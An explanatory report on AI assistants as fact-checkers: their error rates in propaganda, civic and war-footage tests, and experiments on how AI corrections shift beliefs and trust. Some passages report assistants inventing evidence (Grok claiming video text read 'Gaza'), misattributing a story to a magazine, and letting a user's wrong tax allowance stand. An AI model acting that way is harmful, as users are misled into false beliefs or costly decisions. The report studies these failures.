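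Half the participants read the description of each reporter just before the reporter's statement. The rest read it after the statement, once they had answered questions about what they thought had happened. About 45 minutes later, all participants rated their agreement with statements blaming the company. The correction worked less well when participants knew in advance that the blogger who made it had low credibility. Learning this afterwards made no difference to how well the correction worked, although participants still rated the blogger as less credible.

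If this result applies to fact-checkers, learning of a mistake will make people resist later corrections but won't undo the effect of earlier ones. The evidence is indirect, because participants only read a brief description of a past error. They didn't rely on the corrector and then discover that he had been wrong. The error was also presented together with the label "blogger", so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

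Disagreement between fact-checkers is another sign that at least one of them is wrong, or that the claim is hard to judge. The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* describes a study by Lim of 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from *The Washington Post*. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, and the outlets gave the same rating to 49 of them (64%) and close ratings to another 22. Wack and Warren report that in a study by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X and agreed 59.3% of the time.

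If two equally reliable fact-checkers give opposite verdicts, and each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, the verdicts cancel out and readers should return to what they believed before. There seems to be as little research on whether readers do this or lose faith in both fact-checkers as there is on the effect of a mistake. Readers of human fact-checks rarely see conflicting verdicts, because outlets seldom check the same statement, but an assistant's user can get them in seconds by asking a second assistant or the same one again.

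### Three predictions for AI assistants

The results for human correctors suggest that an AI assistant's correction will reduce belief in a false claim even among people who distrust the assistant, but by less than among people who trust it. If the numbers for warning labels also apply to AI assistants, belief should fall a little under half as much among the most distrustful people as it does on average. The prediction fails if distrustful people's belief in the claim stays the same or grows stronger. Of the three predictions, this one has the best support, because its evidence comes from thousands of people.

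Correcting people probably also reduces their trust in an assistant. Even people who accept the correction would probably trust the assistant less after an accurate "false" verdict than after an accurate "true" one. A fair test requires that every verdict be accurate and that participants know this. Otherwise, experimenters could confuse trust lost by correcting people with trust lost by being wrong.

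The third prediction is that seeming honest and impartial will matter more than seeming expert. An error that looks like political bias should therefore weaken an assistant's corrections more than an equally serious error that looks like ignorance.

This prediction has the weakest support, especially for impartiality. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) distinguish dishonesty, which involves an intent to deceive, from bias, which is a skewed view that may be sincere. Guillory and Geraci's results and those of Ecker and Antonio's first experiment concern trustworthiness. The experiment with the Blue and Red Fact-Checkers tested bias more directly, and the corrections worked well even though participants knew about the bias.

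### How an assistant differs from a human fact-checker

In most of the human experiments, the researchers chose who saw a correction. But people who use an assistant have usually asked for a verdict, and those who distrust it may not ask. The prediction about distrustful people therefore matters most where they see verdicts without asking, such as in Grok's replies under other people's posts or AI-generated search answers.

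People who do ask can choose their assistant, and some may pick one they consider friendly to their side. This could be why Grok attracts more Republicans and Perplexity more Democrats. If so, a Republican might accept a correction from Grok that he would resist from PolitiFact. But the pattern could have other causes, such as differences in who knows about each bot.

People may also distrust a correction less when they have asked for a verdict. Journalists who debunk claims drew suspicion partly because their verdicts surprised people, and a person who asks whether something is true knows that the answer may be no. In September 2026, Wack and Warren had a survey company ask 1,000 US adults how often Grok answers "true" when people ask it to check a claim. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, close to the actual figure, so a "false" verdict shouldn't surprise people much. An assistant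 that answers a question also looks less like someone seeking attention. These advantages may not apply to someone whose post Grok publicly contradicts, because that person didn't ask for a verdict.

An assistant also confirms claims far more often than professional fact-checkers do. If confirming a claim makes a source seem trustworthy, an assistant could regain some of the trust it loses by correcting people.

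The reasons for trusting a fact-checker's honesty don't transfer easily to an AI assistant either. A journalist who publishes careless verdicts may lose her reputation or her job, which gives readers a reason to expect care from her. An assistant has no career to lose, and although its maker can lose customers, one wrong answer about bus fares will hardly affect a large company. But people may find it reassuring that a program has no personal ambitions. It isn't obvious which of these will affect trust more, and experiments with journalists can't settle the question.

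A human fact-checker's mistake is usually in one article, which the editor can correct for later readers, whereas a model that has learned something false may repeat it in thousands of separate conversations. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same claim, all get the same wrong answer, and each has a 1% chance of discovering the error. The probability that at least one of them will discover it is above 99.99%. If that person posts a screenshot, many others will learn about the error without seeing any of the model's correct answers. If they see ten screenshots of the same error, they may also count them as ten independent errors.

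An assistant's past record is also a poorer guide to its current accuracy than a journalist's, because companies replace the model behind it. People who judge the brand by an old version may resist accurate corrections or believe wrong ones. Experiments on trust in AI can age quickly for the same reason. Amaddio and colleagues, for example, used an accuracy of 67% to represent the best automated fact-checkers available when they designed their study.

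Their results also suggest that competence may matter more for machines than for people. They told some participants that an AI fact-checker was 97% accurate and others that it was 67% accurate, then showed them a correction, attributed to it, of a false claim about gun ownership and crime. People continued to believe the claim more if it suited their prior views, but this tendency was weaker among those told that the system was 97% accurate. An accuracy figure is close to a direct statement of expertise, which had no detectable effect in the human experiments. But the study didn't vary the system's honesty, so it doesn't show whether competence or honesty matters more. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on how people respond to AI and human labels as mixed, though in one 2020 experiment fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than AI labels did.

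Ownership is the most awkward difference between human fact-checkers and AI assistants. Readers mostly ask whether a human fact-checker or their organisation is biased, but with an assistant they may suspect the company that trained it or the person who controls that company, as happened when Grok began posting about "white genocide". To keep participants from suspecting that the AI fact-checker's developers had a stake in the answer, Amaddio and colleagues told them in their first study that a non-partisan group had funded it, an assurance that real assistants lack.

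The harm from this suspicion may depend on the claim being corrected. An assistant that leans towards its owner's politics resembles the Blue and Red Fact-Checkers, whose corrections mostly worked. An assistant that denies an accusation against its owner is more like the mine employee who says the mine is clean, and in Ecker and Antonio's first experiment, corrections from untrustworthy sources had no detectable effect. People might therefore accept Grok's corrections on most political topics but dismiss its verdicts about Elon Musk, even when those verdicts are accurate.

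## How often AI verdicts are wrong

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of bad answers from AI assistants ranged from 7% to more than half, depending on which assistant the testers chose, what kind of claim they asked about and what they counted as an error.

### Propaganda and civic questions

Assistants do fairly well on false stories that somebody has already debunked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. The testers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it.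 They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web.

All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question. Across the 180 answers, they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 answers, or 7%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, and the rest, nearly a fifth, were muddled. When the testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't say that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, so someone who read only the first would be misinformed. The chatbots' error rate is 7% if muddled answers like this one count as correct and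 about 25% if they count as errors.

NPR also looked at the first page of results from four search engines. On 18 of 120 pages (15%), the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the results failed more often than the links did, although Google's were mostly right and Bing's mostly wrong. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. The summaries' failures matter because people see them without asking for a verdict.

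The result also depends on who made the model. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, and the chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions about British civic matters every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on matters of democratic importance. Many answers were reliable, few were outright false, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, their answers were clearly inconsistent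 in a handful of cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

Asking every day matters because a single test can easily miss an intermittent error. If an assistant gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random, it has a 90% chance of passing one test but less than a 0.1% chance of getting through ten weeks of daily tests without a mistake.

### How often "false" is a false alarm

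Every narrative in the NPR test was false, so an assistant that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test could show how often assistants accepted false claims but not how often they rejected true ones. Rejecting true claims can leave people worse at telling true news from false. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues studied this risk using ChatGPT's verdicts (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023).

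Grok's verdicts on X allow a rough estimate of both errors. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve. If Perplexity was always right and Grok gave 100 verdicts of each kind, about 20 of the "false" verdicts would be false alarms and about 16 of the "true" verdicts would be misses. Grok would then have called 80 of 96 false claims false (h = 0.83) and 20 of 104 true claims false (f = 0.19). A "false" verdict from an assistant with those rates should lower Ana's belief in free buses from 70% to about 35%.

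Perplexity also makes mistakes, so this estimate makes Grok look worse than it is when only Perplexity was wrong, and better when both made the same mistake. The estimate also leaves out the fifth of posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. Perplexity judged 100 of the 167 such claims it could resolve to be accurate, so Grok may often hedge about claims that are true.

### When fact-checkers disagree

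Another way to measure accuracy is to compare an assistant's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the newest version of the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in an earlier version based on 100 posts, where Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Perplexity's bot scored 57.7% in that version. Grok 3 dates from early 2025 and xAI has since replaced it, so the 57.9% figure may not describe the Grok that people use now.

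It would be a mistake to conclude that Grok was wrong on the other 42% of posts. Suppose that every verdict is either "true" or "false", that each fact-checker is right with probability q, and that they err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 59.3%, q must be about 0.72. By the same reasoning, Grok would be correct about 68% of the time. An assistant that was always right would agree with these fact-checkers only about 72% of the time, so anyone who treated agreement as accuracy would think it was wrong on more than a quarter of posts.

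The real ratings also allowed for claims that were partly true. In the earlier version of the study, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third. Competent people can disagree in the same way about a post saying that crime is "out of control", since one may check the trend and another the level.

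On claims like that, an "error" is only a verdict that differs from some expert's judgement. The word has a clearer meaning when a document or an original recording can settle the matter, as a fare table would settle Ana's question. An assistant that calls an AI-generated picture a real photograph is plainly wrong. Assistants can disagree with fact-checkers in both kinds of case, so we can't tell from a low rate of agreement how many plain mistakes an assistant makes.

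Testers also differ on whether to count faults in the explanation. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes a study in which journalists at 22 public service media organizations judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but poor sourcing (31%) was more common than factual inaccuracy (20%). NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Unsupported claims may well be true, however. Most of these lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

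### How often models guess

When an assistant doesn't know something, it can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. It calls the result a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

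The rate is the share of questions a model got wrong among those it failed to answer correctly. Because it leaves out every question the model answered correctly, it will usually be much higher than the share of all its answers that were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The last column below gives the same conversion for the other two October models. Claude's row uses its net score of 48, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

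| | Guessing rate | Correct, of all questions | Incorrect, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

Of the three models, Claude gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so its 59% applies only to the fairly small share it didn't get right. If it got 70% right, for instance, it would be wrong on 59% of the other 30%, or about 18% of all questions.

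Companies have had little reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, so a model scores higher by attempting every question. Even so, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement gave a far lower "hallucination rate" for the same model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the figure was first 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were clearly measuring different things, and neither number means much to a reader who doesn't know what the questions were and which answers the denominator included.

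Artificial Analysis tests what a model can recall, but an assistant checking a claim can usually search. The test's guessing rates therefore can't be used as error rates for fact-checks. They are most relevant when a search finds nothing useful and the assistant has to decide whether to answer anyway.

### A fake airport video and 312 answers

One such case came in June 2025, in the first days of a war between Israel and Iran. An X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and claimed it showed Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv. The video got more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted it was real, challenged others to check with Grok, and tagged Grok. Grok replied that the video was "likely fabricated".

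DFRLab counted 353 requests to Grok about the video and 312 replies, which varied widely and sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% said the damage was real but at a different airport. Some replies cited a real missile attack on Ben Gurion in early May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok supported some of these answers by claiming that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

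The note, a public correction, was visible by 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but some later replies still called the footage real. A user who asked once saw one answer, so the scale of the inconsistency became clear only when DFRLab's researchers compared hundreds of replies. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video as real, two users who each asked once would have received different verdicts 43% of the time and the same false confirmation about 10% of the time.

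Grok's mistakes about another fake from the same days suggest how accurate reporting can mislead an assistant. It accepted an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported real events in the war, which made the video plausible but didn't show that it was authentic. But Grok consistently said, in more than 170 replies, that it could not verify a written rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel.

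Grok made similar mistakes after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In answers to Full Fact, it misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel Aviv and a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile strike. It also labelled a fake image of a funeral for Iranian children as genuine.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* gives a more favourable picture of Grok in the same war. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, found that Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April. After a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, several posts claimed that genuine footage of the strike came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings to people who asked. But ASL19 analysed only replies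 that mentioned Factnameh, so its sample can't show how often Grok was wrong when it had no fact-check to cite. Giving assistants good evidence in advance might help, but in a war somebody has to produce that evidence first.

### Where errors cluster

A large share of the known errors involve images. In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began drafting neutral questions about claims they were about to cover and putting them to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT before publishing. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before its articles came out and six from after. Of the 33, 27 involved a picture or video. In 14 of those, at least one assistant took a fake or edited image for a real one, such as an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight. In most of the others, an assistant put genuine footage in the wrong place or year.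 Grok was among the assistants that erred in 23 of the 33 cases, and ChatGPT in nine.

These counts can't be turned into an error rate without the number of correct answers, and Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached ChatGPT through a developer channel, which isn't how most people use it, and had supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles were already online for Gemini to find. Even a published article didn't always help in the trial, where two Gemini models went on saying that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission was real.

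AI assistants are also more often wrong about events too new for fact-checkers to have covered. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that models failed to reject 7% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 24% of those that none had. Fact-checkers may have picked stories that were easier to refute, so their articles may not account for the whole difference.

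Propagandists can benefit when a subject has little coverage. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked ten leading models about false corruption stories from a Russian influence campaign, several repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. Some of the stories named a specific hotel or villa, and a search for such an obscure name may turn up little besides the story itself. Accuracy also depends on language. When Stanford's AI institute, HAI, audited six chatbots on fresh news, the chatbots did worse in Hindi. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were primarily in English, even though five of the six regional BBC services in the study publish in other languages.

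AI tools can also wrongly dispute genuine material about new events. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an automated note-writer on X disputed a genuine video of the 2025 "No Kings" protests in the United States and later acknowledged the error. Indicator, which tracks requests to Grok, thinks Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict.

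AI assistants make less obvious mistakes when rules vary by place. In its October benchmark, Full Fact found that several models gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different rules. Such an answer can be correct for most people who ask and still mislead others about what they are entitled to. Out-of-date pages can also lead to misleading answers. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* records that a chatbot in 2024 gave £7,500 as the amount above which British parties must declare a donation, months after the threshold had risen to £11,180. Full Fact found the same kind of error in newer models two years later.

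AI assistants can leave a false detail uncorrected when the user doesn't ask about it directly. The British consumer group Which? asked several assistants for advice on ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, according to TechRound, and anyone who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules. Which? also reports that Copilot wrongly said passengers always get a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight, and that Meta AI misstated the time limits and amounts for compensation.

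## How far accurate AI corrections change beliefs

Accurate corrections from an AI can weaken beliefs that people hold firmly. The best-known evidence concerns conspiracy theories, which psychologists often thought resistant to counterevidence. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,044 believers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated that belief from 0 to 100, and then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model argued against the theory with some participants, answering the evidence they had offered for it, and discussed an unrelated topic with a control group.

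The conversations about the theory lowered belief in it by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 would typically end near 64. The effect was still there two months later. It appeared for many theories and among people with entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered also fell.

If these ratings were probabilities, Bayes' rule would lower a belief from 80% to 64% after a single "false" verdict from a source that is right about 69% of the time, and to 31% if the source is right 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a conversation contains many arguments and a rating isn't quite a probability, but people seem to have responded cautiously to a model that was nearly always right. A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

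In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when it published the notice. The figure of 2,044 believers comes from the corrected data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

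AI corrections seem to change beliefs mainly through the evidence the model presents. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the procedure with 1,297 people who talked to GPT-4, and the effect on beliefs persisted in most of them. It disappeared when the model had to persuade without counterevidence, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025).

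### In the days after an assassination

If AI corrections change beliefs by supplying facts, they should be less persuasive just after a shocking event, when little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this twice in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 Americans within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All held conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed these views with a model that argued against them, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to the model about something else. The table shows how much more belief fell in the first group than in each of the others, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

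| | Compared with an unrelated conversation | Compared with a list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt on Trump** | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| **Murder of Kirk** | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Conspiracy ratings in the two experiments averaged about 64, so a fall of seven points is roughly 11%, about half the fall for older theories. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when the gunman's motives were unknown, the model used fewer facts and arguments than it did with classic conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. It didn't increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was almost no official explanation to trust. People can apparently give up part of a false belief before a true explanation is available.

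The evidence that one conversation protects people against the next conspiracy theory is weaker. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a second gunman hid on Trump's property. Among people who had debated the first attempt with the model, the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people were about half those of other participants. But the same kind of conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church soon afterwards. It did lower general conspiracy belief by about three points a month later, though this effect was barely statistically significant.

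### Conversations, articles and short fact-checks

An AI can also rebut a falsehood before people meet it, which researchers call prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* with 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Nine in ten talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. The treatment group's material rebutted rumours about either faulty voter rolls or voting by non-citizens, while the control group's material covered neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours, including one about "ghost voters" in New Mexico.

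The rebuttals lowered confidence in the rumours immediately, and the effect persisted in a second survey of 4,385 voters the week after the election. Confidence also fell in rumours that a participant's own material hadn't addressed. Trust in the election rose before the vote, but the researchers didn't find an effect of that size afterwards. They suspect the result had changed people's trust by then, since voters tend to have more confidence in an election their side has won.

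The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, whereas in the assassination experiments a conversation worked better than a list of facts. The results may differ because Linegar and colleagues put the same content into both formats, while the list of facts was the same for everyone, whatever theory they held. The advantage of a conversation may be that the AI can choose its argument to suit the person. If so, a well-chosen article could work as well for a rumour that everyone believes for the same reason. The election study could also have missed a small difference between the formats, because so few voters got the article.

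Most real corrections are much shorter than these conversations. Ana gets a few sentences about bus fares from an assistant that nobody has instructed to change her mind. In a survey experiment closer to her situation, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. Those studies used other claims and participants, so the comparison shows only that the effects are of similar size.

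Correcting someone's belief about one claim doesn't necessarily make them better at judging the next. Over a month, Rani and colleagues asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, sometimes after discussing them with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% in sessions with the chatbot. But by the fourth week, participants' accuracy when judging new items alone had fallen by 15.3%, mostly because they had become worse at spotting fakes. The researchers attribute this to reliance on the AI. The sample was small, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but such a decline would matter to anyone who checks some claims with an assistant and judges the rest unaided.

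### Whether an AI label weakens the correction

People in the 2024 conspiracy study knew they were talking to an AI. The Decoder suggested that this may have helped, because they may have trusted a supposedly neutral machine more than they would a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. All talked to an AI, but the researchers described it to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

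Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They concluded that their chatbot reduced belief despite people's perception of it as an AI, so that perception seems to have weakened the correction. This may be partly because conspiracy theories about health can feel personal. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* cites earlier work in which people relied on AI more for technical subjects than for emotional or moral ones. This explanation is a guess, and one reason to doubt it is that Boissin and colleagues' participants chose their own topics, some of which were presumably emotional.

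In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury report three experiments with 3,978 people in total. The researchers presented written fact-checks as either human work or AI-assisted. The AI had supposedly either written the whole fact-check or only retrieved one written by a human. Reading the fact-checks improved discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, even when participants knew about the AI and had no favourable attitude towards it.

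Experiments on policy opinions give more precise estimates, although they don't involve correcting false claims. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for a policy by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The shift was about one point smaller when the label named an AI author instead of a human one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested an AI label on a persuasive chatbot. Almost everyone remembered the label afterwards, and the results ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did reduce its influence. This fits the idea that listeners care about a source's motives, and it suggests that an assistant with an obvious aim could lose influence even if an AI label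 alone would not reduce it.

On this evidence, labeling an accurate correction as AI-generated usually makes it only slightly less effective, though the health experiment suggests that the label can sometimes do more harm. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) quotes a description of the conspiracy conversations as working "even for people who strongly distrust AI." Martel and Rand found that human fact-checkers' corrections also work on people who distrust fact-checkers.

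### The machine heuristic

An AI label can change what people think of a correction, even if it doesn't change how far they believe it. Researchers explain this with the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge a machine's output by their general beliefs about machines. The best-known version is the assumption that machines are objective and precise, but *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a positive and a negative form. Ana might trust a program to read a bus fare table exactly and without taking sides (the positive form), but doubt that it can tell whether her neighbour is joking (the negative form). Because one person can hold both beliefs, an AI label may raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

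In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 Americans that either a human or an AI had flagged misinformation. They also varied whether the fact-checker compared the claim with evidence, looked for typical features of fake news, or gave no explanation. How much participants trusted the fact-checker depended on how strongly they thought of machines as objective and precise, and how strongly they thought of them as lacking human judgement. Participants understood the evidence-based method better than the feature-based one, but it was also more likely to remind them that a machine lacks human judgement, possibly because weighing evidence seems like a human task. An assistant that explains its checking clearly may therefore also draw attention to what people think it can't do.

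*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment with 480 people that compared fact-checks labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both together. Both labels that mentioned AI made people think more about the typical qualities of machines. Yet participants rated the AI's fact-checks lower in quality and viewed them more negatively. Collaboration between a human and an AI raised the quality ratings, perhaps because the human supplies the judgement that people think the machine lacks.

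The belief that machines are objective may matter most for people who distrust other people. Lan and colleagues ran an experiment with 506 participants on news about conspiracy theories. Among those most inclined to see hidden agendas, an AI fact-checker could increase the intention to act against the false story, for instance by warning others, because it made them think of machines as objective. The researchers suggest that such people see human fact-checkers as part of a powerful group with an agenda.

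People also trust a chatbot more when its style is conversational, because they think less about a machine's lack of human intuition, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. This could explain some of the conflict between experiments, since a label above a written fact-check may remind people of that lack, while a friendly conversation makes them think about it less.

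### Liking the source and believing the claim

People's ratings of a fact-checker's trustworthiness or quality may not match how much it changes their beliefs about a claim. Ana may think that a program is a poor judge of local gossip and still stop expecting free buses once it has shown her the fare table. She can check the table herself, so whether it convinces her doesn't depend much on her opinion of the program. The low ratings that Zhang and colleagues found for an AI's fact-checks therefore don't show that those fact-checks corrected fewer people.

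In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. Large changes in belief were more common when the models argued against the theory, but participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory. The trust result resembles the distrust of journalists who debunk claims, and gives some support to the prediction that assistants also lose trust by correcting people. That support is limited because the models could lie when they argued for the theory, so the two groups heard arguments that differed in more than their conclusions.

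A correction's effect on behaviour can differ from its effect on belief. Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed containing true and false political posts. Fact-checks reduced their engagement with misleading posts, especially when an AI had done the checking, according to an LSE article (2025). But Lan and colleagues cite a study in which people remained more willing to share news after an AI fact-check than after a human one, and another, on Covid-19 vaccines, in which AI and human corrections had the same effect on belief. A platform that wants to slow a rumour could reasonably prefer a different fact-checker from a person who wants to know whether the rumour is true.

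### Named models and party loyalty

A fact-check labelled simply "AI" can seem politically neutral. Chae and Tewksbury found that knowing about the AI's role sometimes made Republicans see less political bias in a fact-check. Lan and colleagues also cite experiments in which an AI label made partisans less inclined to favour misinformation from their own side.

A named model can lose this advantage. In the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew Grok had written, but showed no such split over Perplexity's. The obvious explanation is that people associate Grok with Elon Musk and his politics, while fewer have a political opinion about Perplexity. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effect of Musk's reputation from that of other things people know about Grok, such as its past errors.

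Bayes' rule shows how much a name could matter. Suppose two of Ana's neighbours are each 70% sure that the buses will be free, and Grok says they won't be. One neighbour thinks Grok is right 90% of the time, and the other thinks 60%. The first should now be 21% sure that the buses will be free, and the second 61%. The same accurate correction has brought both closer to the truth but left them 40 points apart.

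DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied how people respond to a model when they come to suspect it of bias. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, some read that its training data leaned towards sources friendly to the other party. The strongest version of this warning also included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

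| | No warning | Strongest warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4** | 1.20 | 0.86 |
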